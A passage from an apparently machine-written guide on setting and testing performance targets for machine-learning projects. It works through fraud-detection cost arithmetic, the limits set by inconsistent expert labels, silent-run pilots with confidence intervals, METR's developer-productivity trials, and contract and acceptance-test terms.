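| Alerts | 2,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Frauds caught | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Honest payments flagged | 1,600 | 300 | 0 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 20% | 50% | none |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Losses prevented | $160,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Cost of reviews | $10,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Net benefit | $150,000 | $117,000 | $0 |

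Model A is worth $33,000 a month more than model B, although its accuracy and precision are lower. A model that never raises an alert is as accurate as model B but earns nothing. If the client had asked for at least 99% accuracy, it would have rejected model A and could have accepted the model that never raises an alert.

An alert pays for itself if the loss it prevents, on average, is at least the cost of the review. The break-even precision is therefore

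$$p=\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{loss per fraud}}=\frac{5}{400}=1.25\%$$

Alerts are worth reviewing even if 79 out of 80 turn out to be honest payments. The client's staff may find that absurd until they see the arithmetic. But reviewing every payment would cost $500,000 to prevent $200,000 in losses, because only 0.5% of payments are fraudulent.

The break-even precision of 1.25% applies to each additional alert, not to the average across all alerts. A company that kept lowering model A's threshold until its overall precision fell to 1.25% would lose money on the last alerts, because the model flags the most suspicious payments first and these raise the average. If model A flags everything that model B flags, its other 1,400 alerts catch 100 more frauds, a precision of about 7%, so they are still well worth reviewing.

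The table counts $5 for each review but doesn't show whether the company has enough staff to do the reviews. At ten minutes each, 2,000 reviews a month take about 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. A company with one reviewer would have to raise model A's threshold or hire somebody.

Model A's $33,000 advantage doesn't include the cost of stopping honest customers. Model A flags 1,300 more honest payments than model B, so if each one costs the company about $25 in complaints and lost business, the advantage is gone. Above $25, model B is the better choice. The client may not know what an annoyed customer costs, but will find it easier to judge whether the figure is more or less than $25. The company's accounts also leave out harm to customers. For example, someone whose rent arrives late because of a false alarm may have to pay a penalty. Whoever agrees on the target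 has to decide whether to count that harm.

According to Vogelsang and Borg, Ng advises organisations to judge a machine-learning project by a single number, which makes progress easier to measure. Net benefit is a good candidate because it combines both kinds of error in a unit the client already uses. But it is only as reliable as the $400 and $5 used to calculate it, so the client should see the alerts and the recall next to it. Some clients also need more than one target. A healthcare start-up in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* set different thresholds for different groups of medical staff because some groups tolerated false alarms better than others.

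### Comparing with the present process

Doing nothing is the right baseline only if the client has no existing process. Suppose the payment company's staff already review the 3,000 largest payments each month and catch 250 frauds. That process prevents $100,000 in losses and costs $15,000, a net benefit of $85,000. Model A would increase that net benefit by $65,000 a month and model B by $32,000. If each model costs $20,000 a month to run, the gains shrink to $45,000 and $12,000.

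The same numbers give the minimum that the client should demand. At 2,000 alerts a month, a model with recall $r$ prevents $200,000 × $r$ in losses, and the company pays $10,000 for reviews and $20,000 for the system. To match the present $85,000, it needs

$$r=\frac{85{,}000+10{,}000+20{,}000}{200{,}000}=57.5\%$$

A client who asked for 95% may be surprised to learn that anything above 58% would improve on its current process. It could still set a higher target, for instance to recover the cost of installing the system within a year. The discussion would then be about how quickly the investment should pay off rather than about an advertised percentage.

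Many clients have never measured how well their present process works. The company knows about the 250 frauds its staff caught, but it can only count the others if it learns of them later. Payment fraud is easier to measure than most problems because the victims tend to complain. Without complaints, the company would have to investigate a random sample of the payments that nobody reviewed. Those 97,000 payments contain 250 frauds, so a sample of 2,000 would turn up about five, and reviewing it would cost $10,000. An estimate based on five cases is very rough, so the consultant should give the client a range along with the figure.

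### What the data can support

The client's costs determine what performance would be worth having, but that performance may not be achievable with the available data. Missing information is one limit, as with the identical insurance claims that no model could tell apart. If 1,000 payments look the same on record and 30 of them are fraudulent, a model can only flag the whole group, with a precision of 3%, or miss all 30 frauds. Flagging the group still pays, because the break-even precision is only 1.25%. A project may therefore still be worthwhile when the data limit the performance that can be promised.

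Disagreement among the experts who label the cases sets another limit. Several companies in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* found that their experts' labels were inconsistent, and they developed complex routines for reaching a consensus. Suppose two investigators each judge 90% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

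$$0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$$

If a developer tested a model against one investigator's verdicts, a perfect model would score only 90%, and a model as good as the other investigator would score 82%. A client who insists on 95% on this test is asking for a model that reproduces some of the investigator's mistakes.

The client can find this limit by having two experts independently label the same few hundred cases. If the experts trained together, their agreement rate may overstate their reliability, because they may make the same mistakes. Some questions also have no right answer. The property company, for example, doubted that a model could ever value homes, since a home is worth whatever somebody pays for it.

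Measuring a recent model against experts' answers can understate its performance, because the experts may be less accurate than the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that experts had already solved. The best agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, solved 49, though at first it appeared to have got several more wrong. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution matched the agent's answer. A client who relied on the first count would have underestimated the agent and might have mistaken its score for the limit of what AI can do in physics.

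Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, for which physicists audited six physics benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% after the auditors repaired 29 of the 50 questions or their answers and dropped one. On another, it rose from 47% to 79%, but the auditors kept only 116 of the 202 questions. The number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 to 91, so the percentage rose because there were fewer questions. This correction is fair only if the dropped questions were faulty and not just hard.

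On four of the benchmarks, the auditors checked only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. That saves work, but it misses cases where a faulty answer key gave the model undeserved credit. A client that reviews its own labels should therefore also check a random sample of the cases where the model and the experts agree. It should also hide from the reviewer which verdict came from the model. Otherwise, a vendor whose model performs badly can easily blame the client's labels. Even a careful review will leave some doubt in fraud detection, where investigators can't settle a disputed case by redoing a calculation.

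### A churn model with 30% "accuracy"

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes a project that fell far short of what a business analyst had expected. Passi worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, whose data science team was trying to predict which customers of a subsidiary would soon cancel. The better of the team's two models had an "accuracy" of about 30%, by which the team meant that about 30% of the customers it flagged really did cancel (its precision). The analyst, who worked at the subsidiary, had expected 80% or 90%, and called the project a "silver bullet" that had come down to earth.

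The score did not improve, but the data science team became less disappointed with it. The project manager, Daniel, argued that business staff misunderstand such figures anyway, taking 90% accuracy to mean 90% certainty that the flagged customers will leave. The data scientists said that churn is extremely hard to predict, because a customer may cancel for reasons that aren't in any record, such as an order from the boss. They began to deliver a list of customers ranked by risk instead of labelling each one as likely or unlikely to leave. Martin, the director of data science, said this would play down the 30% and raise the question of how such a score could still be useful.

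The team had a point, because a model with low precision can be profitable if acting on a flag is cheap, as in the payment example. Suppose a phone call costs $20, keeping a customer is worth $1,000, and a call retains one in five of the customers who were about to leave. At 30% precision, each call earns $60 on average (0.3 × 0.2 × $1,000), three times its cost. A ranked list also suits a business that can phone only a limited number of customers.

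Jasper, DeltaTribe's chief technology officer, had yet another priority, which was to find every potential leaver first and improve precision later. In an interview five months after the team had presented its results, Jasper said that the company contacted about 2,700 customers a month, and that it would be "gold" to know these included all of, say, 500 potential leavers. Such a list has 100% recall but only 19% precision, well below the figure that had disappointed Parth. The data scientists had set up their models to avoid flagging customers who were going to stay, which usually lowers recall. Discussing costs at the start might have shown that DeltaTribe's managers disagreed about what they needed.

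There are also good reasons to think the team changed its goal to suit the result. It lost interest in the score only after the score came out low. Passi and Jackson saw this several times at the company, where people broke disappointing numbers into their parts but often accepted good ones without question. The team's argument that 30% is better than nothing also uses the wrong baseline. If DeltaTribe phoned customers at random, some of them would be about to leave, so the model has to beat that share, or the success rate of the calls DeltaTribe already makes.

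DeltaTribe's analysts called the results useful within minutes because the team had shown them which customer attributes the model relied on, and most matched what the analysts already believed. Their judgment didn't depend on any performance figure. When Parth asked why one expected attribute wasn't near the top, Daniel replied that the business might already be dealing with it. If people take a match as confirmation and can easily explain a mismatch, the list of attributes can't reveal a bad model.

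A new target is a sign of better understanding if the client would have chosen it before seeing the score and the model could still fail to meet it. Any model can rank customers, so a ranked list doesn't show that the model works. The pilot that Parth and a colleague then agreed to run was a real test because it would show whether fewer customers cancelled. A consultant can make such changes easier to judge by recording when and why the target changed, and how the current process scores on the new measure.

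A second project at DeepNetwork is a clearer case of changing the goal. Another subsidiary sold lenders and car dealers the details of people looking for loans, and wanted to know which of them had credit scores above 500. Many records gave only a range, and the range from 476 to 525 included scores on both sides of the cut-off. After several attempts, the data scientist deleted all the cases in that range and reached 76%. The data scientist admitted that this was imperfect, but the deleted cases were the hardest ones, and the subsidiary would still have to deal with such people. The business staff still didn't like the 76%, and they did not trust the model enough to pilot it because nobody could explain its decisions.

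Some late changes are legitimate, because some requirements only become clear once people see results. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied 15 months of a project to sort citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from documents and interviews, and found that the project had formally recorded only 40% of them. Most of the requirements had emerged after modelling began. For instance, the developers first tried an official government vocabulary as a comparison and later adopted it as the standard for the themes.

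However, the project never had an agreed threshold for acceptable results, and nobody evaluated whether the classifier was useful in practice. People judged it by technical measures, expert opinion and political considerations, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as failure. Ferreira was an engineer on the team, which gave the researchers unusual access but meant they were partly studying their own decisions.

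A client and a consultant can agree on the decision and the costs at the start, since these depend little on the model, and keep the performance target provisional until the first test. Vogelsang and Borg similarly propose that the specification state an expected performance, which developers can check after training the model, and a desired performance in operation, which they can check only once the system is in use. They tie the expected figure to the training data, but it should come from a test set.

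### Who can say no to a paying client

A consultant who concludes that a client's target is unachievable has to tell the person paying for the work. Seven of Kross and Guo's ten interviewees described earning credibility and then using it to manage clients' expectations. One, at a well-known technology company, could tell people that something was impossible because they remembered earlier answers that had proved right. Another said that clients sometimes want the data scientist to push back, but that this is very difficult when the client is much more powerful. All ten had at least five years' experience, so pushing back is probably even harder for beginners.

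Some interviewees worried that a client who disliked the results would replace them. Half of them also said that clients see their work as "magic". A client who can't see what the work involves can't easily tell a consultant who is honest about a hard problem from one who isn't very good, and may prefer a rival who promises 95%. Kross and Guo did not interview any clients, and clients might remember some of these refusals as excuses.

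Firms can turn a client down most easily when they don't need the contract. The technology chief of one consulting firm in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* reported rejecting clients who understood too little about data and technology, to avoid wasting time and resources. This protects the firm, but the client may then hire someone less careful. Start-ups have less freedom to refuse, and the study found that teams often use accuracy figures to appease investors.

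A consultant who can't afford to refuse can still avoid agreeing to the figure. In the payment example, the consultant could say that the client needs a recall of 58% to beat its present process, that 60% to 80% looks realistic, and that nothing in the data so far supports 95%. This gives the client a decision to make rather than a refusal to dispute. Development Seed, a consultancy, recommends starting with a narrow pilot if any of the main parties is new to machine learning, and agreeing early on what counts as success so that nobody has to change the criteria at the end. Consultancies earn money from pilots, but a failed pilot also costs the client less than a failed full project.

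The client can also make it easier for the consultant to be honest. It could promise a fixed fee for an opinion on whether the project is feasible, whatever the answer. A consultant whose firm hopes to build the system would still have some reason to say yes, so for a large project the client might ask a firm that won't be bidding. Before any results exist, the client should write down how low performance would have to be for it to cancel the project. A consultant will find it much easier to report a recall of 50% if the client has already said it would cancel at 58%.

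## How to test on the client's data before making a promise

A client that has decided to cancel if recall falls below 58% still has to estimate what recall will be in routine use. It can do this with a pilot, a limited trial on its own data or in its own workflow, if the pilot reflects routine use. Many pilots are more like long sales demonstrations. The vendor picks the cases and adjusts the system whenever it fails, and at the end everyone involved judges the pilot by whether they are satisfied.

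A model that scores high on general benchmarks still needs a pilot. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that top Epoch's own index of general capabilities.

### Designing the pilot as a forecast

The payment company described earlier handles 100,000 payments a month, 500 of them fraudulent, and needs a recall above 57.5% at 2,000 alerts a month to beat its present process. Its pilot should use payments as they arrive, including those with missing fields and those made on public holidays. If the vendor asks for a clean sample, the results will only predict performance on clean payments. An archive of solved frauds leaves out the frauds that nobody noticed, which are probably the hardest to catch. The company can add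 archived frauds, which are already labelled, to get a quicker estimate of recall on frauds of that kind, but it has to measure precision on the natural mix of fraudulent and legitimate payments, because precision depends on the base rate.

Developers may use as many older payments as they like to build and adjust the model. The client should keep the answers for the test payments to itself and score the model's output only once. Rewriting a general-purpose language model's instructions after looking at test errors also counts as development and leaks information from the test set, just as retraining would.

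The safest way to collect the test cases is to run the system silently. It scores each live payment, but nobody sees or acts on the score, so its mistakes harm no customers. The present process handles the same payments, which gives the client a direct comparison. A silent run also exposes practical faults that a test on old files can miss, such as a field that staff fill in only after an investigation, or a connection that drops at busy times. At 500 frauds a month, collecting 200 takes about 12 days, though the company then has to wait for customers to complain about the ones its staff missed.

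Before the run starts, the client and the consultant should write down the measure, the number of cases, how they will count cases the system refuses to handle, and which results lead to which decision. For 200 frauds, the Wilson interval introduced earlier gives this rule:

| Frauds caught out of 200 | 95% interval for recall | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 129 or more | Entirely above 57.5% | Deploy |
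| 102 to 128 | Includes 57.5% | Extend the pilot |
| 101 or fewer | Entirely below 57.5% | Stop |

The rule is cautious. A client that can switch the system off cheaply might deploy at 120, because the best estimate of recall would then be 60%, slightly better than break-even.

The client should also decide beforehand how often to check the results. Suppose the true recall is exactly the break-even 57.5%. With a single check at the end, the interval will lie above break-even by luck about 2.5% of the time. If the client checks at five evenly spaced points and deploys at the first good result, the risk rises to about 7%. A client that wants several checks can use a wider interval at each one.

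### What 200 cases can tell

Suppose an insurer pilots a model that forwards incoming letters to one of eight departments, and it chooses correctly for 184 of 200 letters, or 92%. The Wilson interval is

$$\frac{184+1.92}{203.84}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{203.84}\sqrt{200(0.92)(0.08)+0.96}\;=\;91.2\%\pm3.8\%$$

so the true accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from about 87% to 95%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. To halve it, the insurer would need about 800 letters.

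A perfect result also leaves some doubt. If a system makes no errors in 100 cases, the highest error rate $e$ still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies

$$(1-e)^{100}=0.05$$

which gives an $e$ of about 3%. For larger samples the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so the insurer would need 300 flawless cases to support a claim of less than 1% errors, and 3,000 to support less than 0.1%. At 50,000 letters a year, an error rate of 3% means 1,500 letters in the wrong department.

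The insurer also wants to know whether the model is more accurate than the clerks, who correctly sorted 178 of the same 200 letters during the silent run.

| | Clerks right | Clerks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 170 | 14 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 8 |

Only the 22 letters that one got right and the other got wrong help show which is more accurate. The model was right on 14 of them. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so the pilot hasn't shown that the model is more accurate. It may still be worth buying if it is about as accurate and costs less.

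### Choosing the best of twenty prompts

The calculation for 184 letters assumes that the insurer tested one system. Suppose the developers instead wrote 20 prompts (sets of instructions for a language model), tried them all on the same 200 letters, and reported the best. Suppose also that every prompt has a true accuracy of 88%. Chance alone moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of

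$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times0.12}{200}}\approx2.3\text{ points}$$

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected prompt would score about 92%. The developers would report a four-point gain over the typical prompt even though the one they selected was no better.

In practice the gain from luck is usually smaller, because prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same letters. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best score averages about 91%. Some prompts are also better than others, so choosing the highest scorer is still sensible, but it is a mistake to use its score as the forecast.

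To correct this, the developers can run only the winning prompt on 200 new letters, where its earlier luck has no effect, and expect about 88%. If it gets 176 right, the insurer should plan for an accuracy between 83% and 92%. If the developers dislike the result and try 20 more prompts on the same letters, luck can inflate the best score again. It's therefore better for the client to keep several sealed batches than one large set that everybody can open.

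The same inflation occurs when a client tests five vendors and hires the one with the highest score, or runs ten pilots and funds the most impressive one. The winner tends to do worse afterwards, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Putting the forecast into a sentence

If the 184 correct letters came from a fresh set, the consultant could tell the insurer: "We drew 200 letters at random from the March post, and the system sent 184 to the right department. We expect it to be right on 87% to 95% of similar letters. The test covered typed letters in English and the current eight departments, so we would test again before using it for anything else."

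The client can check each part of that forecast later. "About 92% accurate" is easier to remember but leaves out the conditions, and a manager who repeats it may drop the "about". If the client will remember only one figure, 87% is safer to give.

The interval describes the system's long-run accuracy, and accuracy on small batches will vary more. Accuracy on the next 200 letters could easily be anywhere from 86% to 97%. A consultant who reports results weekly should explain this at the start, or the client may mistake an ordinary bad week for a broken promise.

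### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Testing only accuracy can miss the reasons a system fails in daily use. Google developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the model was about 90% accurate in the laboratory. Thailand needed it because the country had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes.

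For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Before it arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Answers usually took another week or two. The model was supposed to give a result in ten minutes.

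Google had designed the model to reject poor images in order to protect its accuracy. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an *MIT Technology Review* article on the study, reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

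A laboratory accuracy figure doesn't account for diseased patients who are missed because the model rejects their images. Suppose a model catches 90% of the diseased patients whose images it accepts, but rejects a fifth of all images. It then finds only 72% of diseased patients by itself (0.8 × 0.9). If half of the rejected patients attend the second appointment and the specialist recognises the disease, the total rises to 82%. The other 18% go undiagnosed, even though the model is just as accurate on the images it grades.

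The model's accuracy seems to have held up in Thailand. Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a separate study of accuracy, probably *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. In detecting sight-threatening disease, the system had an accuracy of 94.7% and a recall of 91.4%, while the specialists who checked its images had a recall of 84.8%. Headlines about an AI that fell short in real life were right about the clinics' experience but could easily mislead readers about the model.

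Google changed the procedure during the research. Its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes having eye specialists review the images that the model couldn't grade, instead of referring those patients automatically. The trade site HIT Consultant later reported that Google was working with the Thai health ministry to bring the model into public hospitals. A client that had stopped after the first complaints would have given up a useful system because of a referral rule it could have changed.

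### METR's trial with software developers

A silent run can't measure the benefit of a tool that helps people work, because the benefit depends on what they do with it. The client has to compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't. Asking staff whether the tool helps is much easier, but their answers can be wrong.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or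 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. At the end, the developers believed they had worked faster, even though they had logged the slower times themselves as they did each task. A company that relied on an exit survey would have recorded a 20% time saving and might have planned its staffing around it.

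The forecasts made before the coin flip also improved the measurement. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but slightly harder tasks had landed in that group by chance, and adjusting for the forecast difficulty reduced the figure to 19%. A client can do the same by having staff estimate each task before they learn whether they may use the tool.

Becker and colleagues looked for causes in interviews and screen recordings. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. They knew their projects well, and the projects were old and averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

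### METR's results since 2025

The tools have improved so much that nobody can still use the 19% slowdown as a forecast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills used in AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the first estimates in February.

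| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and the true gain probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20, so the trial missed the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. A client running a similar trial should draw tasks from the normal queue instead of letting staff nominate them.

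The average also hides differences between tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially. So although developers misjudged the size of the benefit in the first trial, they may have some idea which tasks benefit most.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR suspects that people use AI for extra tasks that used to take too long to be worth doing, such as building a dashboard of little value. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more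 questions. Two of them had public results that METR could see, and it judged that both had overstated the gain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents more than double researchers' output at Anthropic, where staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer model Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold gain between two AI models, but the pilot had no group working without AI. It is now very likely that AI speeds up experienced developers, though nobody has measured precisely by how much.

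A client testing an AI coding tool should measure the work that its staff have reviewed and accepted, rather than the amount of code produced or whether it passes automatic tests. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised coding productivity, but that the gain only partly reached the firms' output. With AI agents, the firms' reviewers took longer and asked for more revisions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

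### Cost and special treatment

Pilots cost money and delay the benefits of a system that works. After paying for the system, the payment company gains $45,000 a month if recall is 80% and loses $15,000 a month if it is 50%. Suppose the company considers the two equally likely, has to commit for the rest of the year if it deploys, and could find out which is right in a two-month silent pilot.

| Over one year | Recall is 80% | Recall is 50% | Average |
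|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once | $540,000 gain | $180,000 loss | $180,000 gain |
| Pilot, then decide | $450,000 gain | $0 | $225,000 gain |

The pilot is worth up to $45,000. But if the company were already 90% sure that recall was 80%, deploying at once would earn $468,000 on average and piloting first only $405,000, so even a free pilot would be a mistake. So the objection about cost is sometimes right, especially for a system that the client can cancel at short notice. But a silent run on payments that the company processes anyway may take a developer only a few weeks. Randomised trials of people at work are far more expensive, and few clients will need one on METR's scale.

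A more serious objection is that a pilot predicts little about routine use because it gets special care. The vendor sends its best engineers, the client picks enthusiastic staff, and someone fixes each problem the same afternoon. In the Thai accuracy study, retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, which a clinic short of specialists could not do.

The client can remove some of the special care a pilot receives by choosing the sites and staff at random and allowing only the support it will pay for later. It should also log every hour of extra help. If the vendor's engineers spent 60 hours a month correcting records during the pilot, the client can either budget for those hours or repeat part of the test without them. When a pilot does receive special care, a bad result is more informative than a good one, because a system that struggles with experts standing by will probably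 do worse without them.

Any short trial will miss some effects. Staff may learn to use a tool better over several months, or become careless about checking its output. A pilot can also become outdated within months, as METR's first trial did. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes standard task libraries and versioned test systems among the emerging remedies. Most clients need only a folder of sealed cases with agreed answers and a note of the model version. When a better model comes out, the client can open a new batch of cases and have a new forecast within days.

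## What to promise in a contract, and what the law requires of performance claims

Even a careful pilot can produce a forecast that is too high, and the contract then determines who pays. A consultant can promise to do the work competently, to reach a certain score on an agreed test, or to improve the client's business by a certain amount. For the payment company from the earlier examples, the promises might look like this:

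| Promise | Example | Who loses if the model disappoints | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and method | Sixty days' work by two engineers, following a written test plan | The client | Nobody has examined the data yet |
| Result on an agreed test | Recall of at least 70% at no more than 2,000 alerts a month | The consultant | A pilot has shown what the data support |
| Business outcome | The vendor earns a fifth of the fraud losses it prevents | Both | The vendor runs a system that already works for similar clients |

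A consultant can promise to work carefully or to achieve a specific result. French lawyers call the first an obligation of means and the second an obligation of result. A consultant who promises only effort is liable for careless work but not for a poor score. The client can make carelessness easier to prove by writing the method into the contract. For example, the contract could require the consultant to keep a sealed test set, compare the model with the client's current process and report all test results, including poor ones.

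Promising a result moves the risk of failure to the consultant, who will charge for it. Suppose the work costs $200,000, the client pays only if the model passes, and the consultant puts the chance of passing at 70%. The consultant has to charge about $286,000 to break even on average. A rival who puts the chance at 95% can make the same promise for about $211,000. A client that takes the lowest bid may therefore hire the most overconfident bidder. If the model fails, the client owes no fee but has still lost time, and may lose more arguing about whether its data were to blame.

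If the client pays by business outcome, the fee depends partly on things the vendor doesn't control. At 80% recall, the detector prevents $160,000 in losses a month and the vendor earns $32,000. If fraud falls by half for unrelated reasons, so does the fee, although the detector works as well as before. The vendor also has a reason to send too many alerts. Suppose it could raise recall to 90% by sending 10,000 more alerts a month. It would earn another $4,000, while the client would prevent another $20,000 in losses and pay $50,000 for the extra reviews. The parties can avoid this incentive by sharing the net benefit compared with the present process, counting the cost of reviews.

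### Paying in stages

Nobody can price a promised result sensibly before examining the data, so the client can buy effort first and a result later. Japan's economy ministry proposed a contract of this kind in its 2018 guidelines on AI, with separate stages for assessment, proof of concept, development and additional training. A version for the payment company could run as follows:

1. **Feasibility.** For a fixed $30,000, the consultant measures the present process, checks the fraud labels, builds a simple model and forecasts a range for recall.
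2. **Development.** The consultant builds the system at agreed daily rates, up to a ceiling.
3. **Acceptance.** The system runs silently on live payments, and the last part of the fee depends on the result.
4. **Operation.** The client pays monthly and can leave at short notice.

The client may stop after any stage and owes nothing for the later ones. It should also keep the labelled payments, the test results and the code it has paid for. Otherwise, another consultant would have to start again, and the client might carry on with a weak project to avoid paying twice.

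Suppose development costs $200,000, a working system is worth $500,000, and half of such projects succeed. A client that skips the feasibility phase gains $50,000 on average. Now suppose the phase stops 80% of the projects that would have failed and, by mistake, 10% of those that would have succeeded. The client then goes ahead 55% of the time and succeeds 45% of the time, so its average gain is

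$$0.45\times500{,}000-0.55\times200{,}000-30{,}000=\$85{,}000$$

The phase is worth paying for even though it sometimes stops a good project, unless the client is buying a ready-made service that they can try for a month and cancel.

In a staged contract, the consultant who assesses feasibility usually hopes to build the system too. By the end of the first stage, they know the data better than any rival, which puts them in a strong position to raise the price. Agreeing on the daily rates and the ceiling at the start removes some of that advantage. Managers who need one figure for the annual budget can use the ceiling, though they might not spend all of it.

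### An acceptance test in outline

An acceptance test is a test agreed in advance that decides whether the delivered work meets the contract. Public templates are of limited help here. The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, but leave acceptance, payment and liability for the parties to settle. The payment company and its consultant could start from these terms, with a lawyer to turn them into clauses:

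| Term | Outline |
|---|---|
| Data | Every payment from a fixed date after the developers stop changing the system, including incomplete records |
| Labels | The client's investigators decide without seeing the model's output, and customer complaints count for 60 days |
| Measure | Recall, at no more than 2,000 alerts a month |
| Threshold | 70% |
| Sample size | The first 800 frauds |
| Uncertainty | The whole 95% Wilson interval must lie above 70%, which takes 586 frauds caught |
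| Refused cases | A fraud that the system cannot score counts as missed |
| Second attempt | One, on new payments |
| Consequence | A pass releases the last 30% of the fee, and a second failure lets the client keep it and leave |

Contracts are most likely to omit the line on uncertainty. If a contract requires only "recall of at least 70%", the parties may later disagree about whether the measured recall must reach 70% or the whole interval around it must be above 70%. The choice matters a great deal when the test is small. The next table shows how often systems of different quality would pass a test on 200 frauds under three possible rules.

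| True recall | Measured recall is at least 70% (140 caught) | Whole interval is above 70% (153 caught) | Interval is not entirely below 70% (128 caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 14% |
| 70% | 53% | 2.5% | 97% |
| 75% | 95% | 35% | Over 99% |
| 80% | Over 99% | 91% | Over 99% |

Under the strict middle rule, a system with 75% recall, better than promised, fails about two times in three. The rule on the right protects the consultant but lets a system with 60% recall pass one time in seven. The strict rule is much fairer with a larger sample of 800 frauds, where a system with 75% recall passes 88% of the time. The payment company sees 500 frauds a month, so collecting 800 takes about seven weeks, plus the wait for complaints.

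A pass mark also makes a large payment depend on one or two cases. The parties could instead let the fee rise gradually with measured recall. Each percentage point of recall prevents about $2,000 in losses a month, so they could start from that figure when setting the scale.

### Who pays when something changes

Suppose a fraud detection system passes its test in March with 80% recall, but its recall drops to 65% by September. To find out why, the consultant can run the current system on the March test payments. If it still catches about 80% of those frauds, the payments have changed. If it now catches 65%, the fault is in the model or the software around it. The parties should store the original outputs along with the payments, since a company that supplies a language model online may have withdrawn the old version by then.

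The simplest way to divide the cost is to charge the party that controls the change:

| Cause | Who pays for the repair and the new test |
|---|---|
| The client adds a type of payment or changes its forms | The client |
| The consultant alters the system | The consultant |
| An outside supplier replaces the underlying model | Whoever chose that supplier |
| Fraudsters change their methods | Both, through maintenance days included in the monthly fee |

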